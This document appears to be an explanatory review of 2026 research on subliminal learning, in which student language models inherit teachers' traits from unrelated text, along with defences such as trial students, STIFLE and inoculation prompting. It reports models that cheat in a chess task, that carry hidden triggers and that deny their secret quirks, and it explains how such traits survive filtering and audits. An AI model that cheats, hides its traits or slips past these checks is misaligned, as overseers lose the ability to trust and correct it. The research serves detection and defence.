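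*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students of the teacher that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the model did before this training. Traits also passed through computer code and step-by-step mathematics. When Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that behaved harmfully across many subjects, its students picked up this behaviour from number sequences, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

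Experimenters usually train a control student on numbers from the same model without the owl instruction. If only the student trained on numbers generated with the instruction comes to prefer owls, training on numbers in general can't be the cause. Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its answers. This sharply reduced the transfer, so in their model the signal lay mostly in how the numbers followed one another rather than in which numbers the teacher favoured.

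The effect mostly required the teacher and student to share a starting model. For example, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that numbers generated by GPT-4.1 didn't pass the love of owls to a Qwen model.

### Why a small training step moves the student towards the teacher

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theorem proved by Cloud and colleagues. If a student model and its teacher start with the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

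A model with a single weight shows why. Suppose this weight affects both how the model continues number sequences and the strength of its preference for owls. The teacher and student both start with a weight of 1.00. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its weight to 1.10, which also raises its probability for the number 437 from 0.20 to 0.22. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers pushes its probability for 437 towards 0.22. This raises the student's weight, which also strengthens its preference for owls.

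The same argument works for billions of weights. Let d be the small change from the starting weights to the teacher's, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If training minimises the squared difference, a step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. To see whether this change points towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

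d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer whenever the two models' outputs differ on the training data. If the student starts from different weights, its J differs from the teacher's, and the product can be negative.

The theorem sets no minimum on how far the student moves toward the teacher, and a student that moves only slightly may not behave differently. Real training also takes thousands of steps and usually uses sampled words instead of exact probabilities. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the owl-loving teacher, which got its trait from an instruction and so had the same weights as the student. Cloud and colleagues found that teachers with fine-tuned traits also pass them on, but the theorem doesn't explain why instructed teachers do.

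### The steering-vector explanation

A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations. Adding it to the activations shifts the model's behaviour, for example towards talking about cats. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that an instruction to love cats acts largely like such a vector, and that the student learns the vector from the teacher's numbers.

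The researchers calculated the vector as the average difference between the teacher's activations with the instruction and with a neutral one. When they added the vector to a model that had no instruction and trained a student on that model's numbers, the student also acquired the preference. Removing the vector from an instructed teacher's activations prevented nearly all of the transfer. During training, the student's activations shifted in a direction similar to the vector. Reversing this shift after training removed more than half of the preference.

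A vector of this kind makes the model mention cats more often. It also has arbitrary side effects that depend on the model, such as making one number slightly more likely. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the side effects. The student learns the vector because doing so reproduces those side effects, and it then mentions cats more often too.

In the shop example, suppose that an instruction to love owls raises the probability of "shut" from 0.47 to 0.49. A single sentence reveals almost nothing about the instruction. In 10,000 sentences, the teacher writes "shut" about 200 times more than a neutral model would, which is about four standard deviations. Training can combine thousands of such small differences, including ones that no human would think to count.

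The explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on a Qwen model. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector never produced the preference, and the students didn't acquire it either. A developer can therefore estimate with little compute whether a suspected trait will transfer, by steering a model towards it before training anything on the model's text.

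### Skills and hidden triggers

Dubiński and colleagues found that subliminal learning can pass on more complicated traits than a favourite animal. In each of their experiments, the student was a copy of the teacher's base model and was trained on text unrelated to the trait.

| Trait | Teacher | Student | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
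| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% if it contains a man's name |
| Trying to cheat in a chess task | nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |
| Share of variation predicted in the outputs of a small random network | 92% | 38% | 27% for a simple linear formula |

The letter-counting student trained only on the teacher's written answers to ordinary requests. The other three students also received the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which contain far more information than the one chosen token. Without those probabilities, a student learned nothing useful about the random network. A student could still learn the French trigger without them, but it needed 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate never exceeded 17%. A developer who shares only finished text therefore passes on less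 information than one who also shares probabilities.

These results don't fit the steering-vector explanation well. Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on letter counting, and it reached only 48.8%. When the count was above 10, the vector got no answers right, while the student got 11.1% right. A single vector at one layer may explain simple preferences but not everything a student can inherit.

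### Filtering by meaning and rewriting the text

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a trait can pass through wording alone. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other things, such as microscopes. A judge model discarded every paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness, and a keyword filter removed anything related to the animal. They then trained a copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

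The student's preference for dolphins was 19.1 points higher than that of a control trained on paraphrases written by a neutral copy. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and only 2 to 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls. The result for owls could be due to chance.

The preference transferred about as well when the sentences contradicted it. When a teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults about them, the student's preference for dolphins rose by 18.1 points. The neutral copy's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so the frequent mention of dolphins didn't cause the rise. A second judge rejected only about 2% of the unrelated paraphrases that the first had accepted, but no human systematically checked whether the paraphrases were faithful.

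This complicates paraphrasing as a defence. A paraphraser replaces the original wording with its own, so it could also pass its traits to a student that shares its base model.

Removing obvious examples of a trait from training text may not help either. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used 14 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained to have a secret quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained student models on these models' answers to everyday requests, with and without the answers that visibly showed the quirk. The two groups admitted to the quirks about equally often.

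Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that traits planted on purpose can also survive filtering and rewriting by another model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, report that later researchers traced at least some of that transfer to faint hints of meaning in the text. Language-model judges and people could often identify the planted preference from the data. A better judge might help in such cases, but a developer can't assume that text is harmless just because a search found nothing.

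### No message and no code

Unlike steganography, subliminal learning needs no hidden message, no shared key and no intent to influence the student. The closest thing to a key is the starting model that the teacher and student have in common.

Several of the earlier tests therefore don't apply. There is no code for an auditor to decipher, and recomputing the sampled tokens finds no tampering because the software sampled them correctly. The steganographic gap compares what two readers can do with a text, so it can miss a trait that appears only after a model is trained on the text.

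Counting how often a model uses each number sometimes helps. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. The random sequences still produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in small Pythia models and 5 to 36% in the larger OLMo models. This differs from Cloud and colleagues' shuffling result, so the amount of signal in the frequencies seems to vary between models. An auditor who has a neutral version of the teacher can compare the two models' frequencies, but can't tell from a difference which trait caused it or whether that trait is harmful.

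### Using a different base model

The simplest precaution is to train a student whose base model differs from the teacher's. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on text from the Qwen model that had learned to count letters. The Nemotron model scored 9.5% on letter counting, about the same as a control's 9.3%. It was able to learn the task, since it reached 80.9% when trained on it directly. In Prasanna and colleagues' experiment, students were also much less likely to reveal the teacher's quirk when they had a different base model.

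But using a different base model doesn't give complete protection. Tang and colleagues trained many small Pythia students on number sequences under various settings and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
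| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The typical effect in the last row is tiny, but the largest was 61 points. Weak transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. So transfer doesn't require a shared starting point, although having one guarantees the direction of the first small step. Some of the strongest results between different models came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, so they may overstate the risk in ordinary use.

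Changing the base model gave no consistent protection when the students learned from the teacher's probabilities, partly because those probabilities include words such as "bear" even if they never appear in the text. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the training signal, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one.

### Tracing the source of the text

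A developer has to know which model wrote the text before choosing an unrelated base model. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data come from and testing the model that generated them, but they didn't test how well this works. In their experiments, the teacher's trait came from its instructions, so recording the model's name isn't enough. The record should also include the exact version, the instructions it received and any model that later paraphrased the text.

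Testing a teacher for traits is useful, but how strongly it shows a trait is an imperfect guide to how much its students will inherit. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference by training them on documents about a favourite animal. When they moved the statements of preference from the end of each document to the start, the teachers' own preference hardly changed, but much less of it passed to the students. Writing the statements in the first person made the teachers' preference stronger and the transfer weaker. The teacher's own training data may therefore matter too.

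### Training a trial student

The most direct check is to train a student model on the text and see what changes. The developer should also train a control model on similar text from a source without the suspected trait, then ask both models the same questions. This test can miss a trait, depending on how it is run.

**Training settings.** A trial should match the settings and amount of data of the full training run, because a small trial that trains all the weights could find nothing even though the full run passes on the trait. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The adapter's rank limits how complicated a change it can make. Feng and colleagues trained students on number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. With 25,800 sequences, a student with all its weights trained named cats 3% of the time, and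 one with a rank-1 adapter did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also produced a strong preference for cats, so the effect doesn't generally depend on LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that it does, after finding no transfer when training all the weights. A low-rank adapter with a well-chosen learning rate would be a sensible second trial because it is more sensitive to simple traits.

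The trait may appear only in a context like the one used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a student with Qwen's standard system prompt, which tells the model what it is. The student named wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt, but only 12.9% with an empty one. Testers should use the training prompt as well as the prompts planned for deployment.

Testers can miss a trait if they ask only for one-word answers. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but they brought up the teacher's animal in stories and everyday answers. Zhao and Zhong found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) that students can also acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's exact one, so a tester who counts only the word "wolf" will miss a student that prefers wolverines.

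*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) reports that the same trait may transfer strongly in one run and not at all in another. Nief and colleagues found that random choices in generating the data mattered much more than those in training, so a developer should repeat the trial on several batches of text.

Even a careful trial can miss a trait that appears only in response to a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues' student model answered in French only when the prompt contained a woman's name, so a tester who used no names would have noticed nothing unusual.

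Questioning a trial student can also reveal quirks that its teacher hides. The 14 Llama models with secret quirks had learned to deny them. Under the most direct questioning, they admitted to them 22% of the time on average, compared with 65% for their students. The students seem to have learned the quirks more readily than the habit of hiding them. The 65% comes from the most revealing stage of each student's training, which is reasonable because a real auditor could also test every stage. Students of a model with no quirk rarely confessed falsely, except about two quirks that the original model also appeared to admit to when pressed.

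### Searching for traits that nobody suspects

Behavioural tests work best when the tester knows what to ask. Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, finds a trait without that knowledge. It assumes that a teacher passes on its trait in much the same way whatever the task, while the skills a student learns vary with the task.

The developer has the teacher write text for several different tasks and trains a separate copy of the base model on each. Suppose that three copies move by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the direction of the trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 along the direction of some skill. The skill has the larger average, but the trait is far more consistent. Dividing each average by its variance gives

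trait: 1 / 0.0067 ≈ 150,

skill: 6 / 10.7 ≈ 0.56.

STIFLE does this for all directions at once and returns the one that stands out. The developer can then exaggerate the change in that direction to see its effect. In the experiments, models with the exaggerated change began mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the right amount of the change suppressed the preference and left performance on the tasks almost unchanged.

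The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it on only one Qwen model, with animal preferences that came from the same instruction in every task. A trait that appears only in certain situations might not be consistent enough to find.

Other methods examine a single student or the text itself. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the trait of nearly every student they tested from its weights alone. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that comparing a model's activations before and after training on a narrow subject can reveal the subject, which may also help detect hidden traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes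 a way to recover the trait from the training data as a readable prompt. This method was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of an instruction.

### Reducing transfer during training

If the developer already knows the trait, inoculation prompting can reduce its transfer. This method adds the instruction that produces the trait, such as "You love owls", to the training examples. The student's weights then need to change less to match the teacher's wording, because the instruction already accounts for the teacher's habits. Prasanna and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the transfer of an animal preference while the student still gained the teacher's mathematical ability. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026) reports that a different control during training reduced the transfer of malicious responses from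 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

Prasanna and colleagues found that using fewer different examples and repeating them more often also reduced the transfer and preserved the gains in mathematics. This is consistent with Feng and colleagues' finding that new examples strengthen transfer much more than repeated ones do. Developers can take this precaution without knowing the trait, but it conflicts with their usual practice of getting as much varied data as they can.

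Feng and colleagues also found that common penalties on large changes to a student's weights can strengthen the transfer of simple preferences. This is probably because such a preference is one of the simplest changes that fit the teacher's text. A developer who adds a penalty as a precaution should therefore run the trait tests again.
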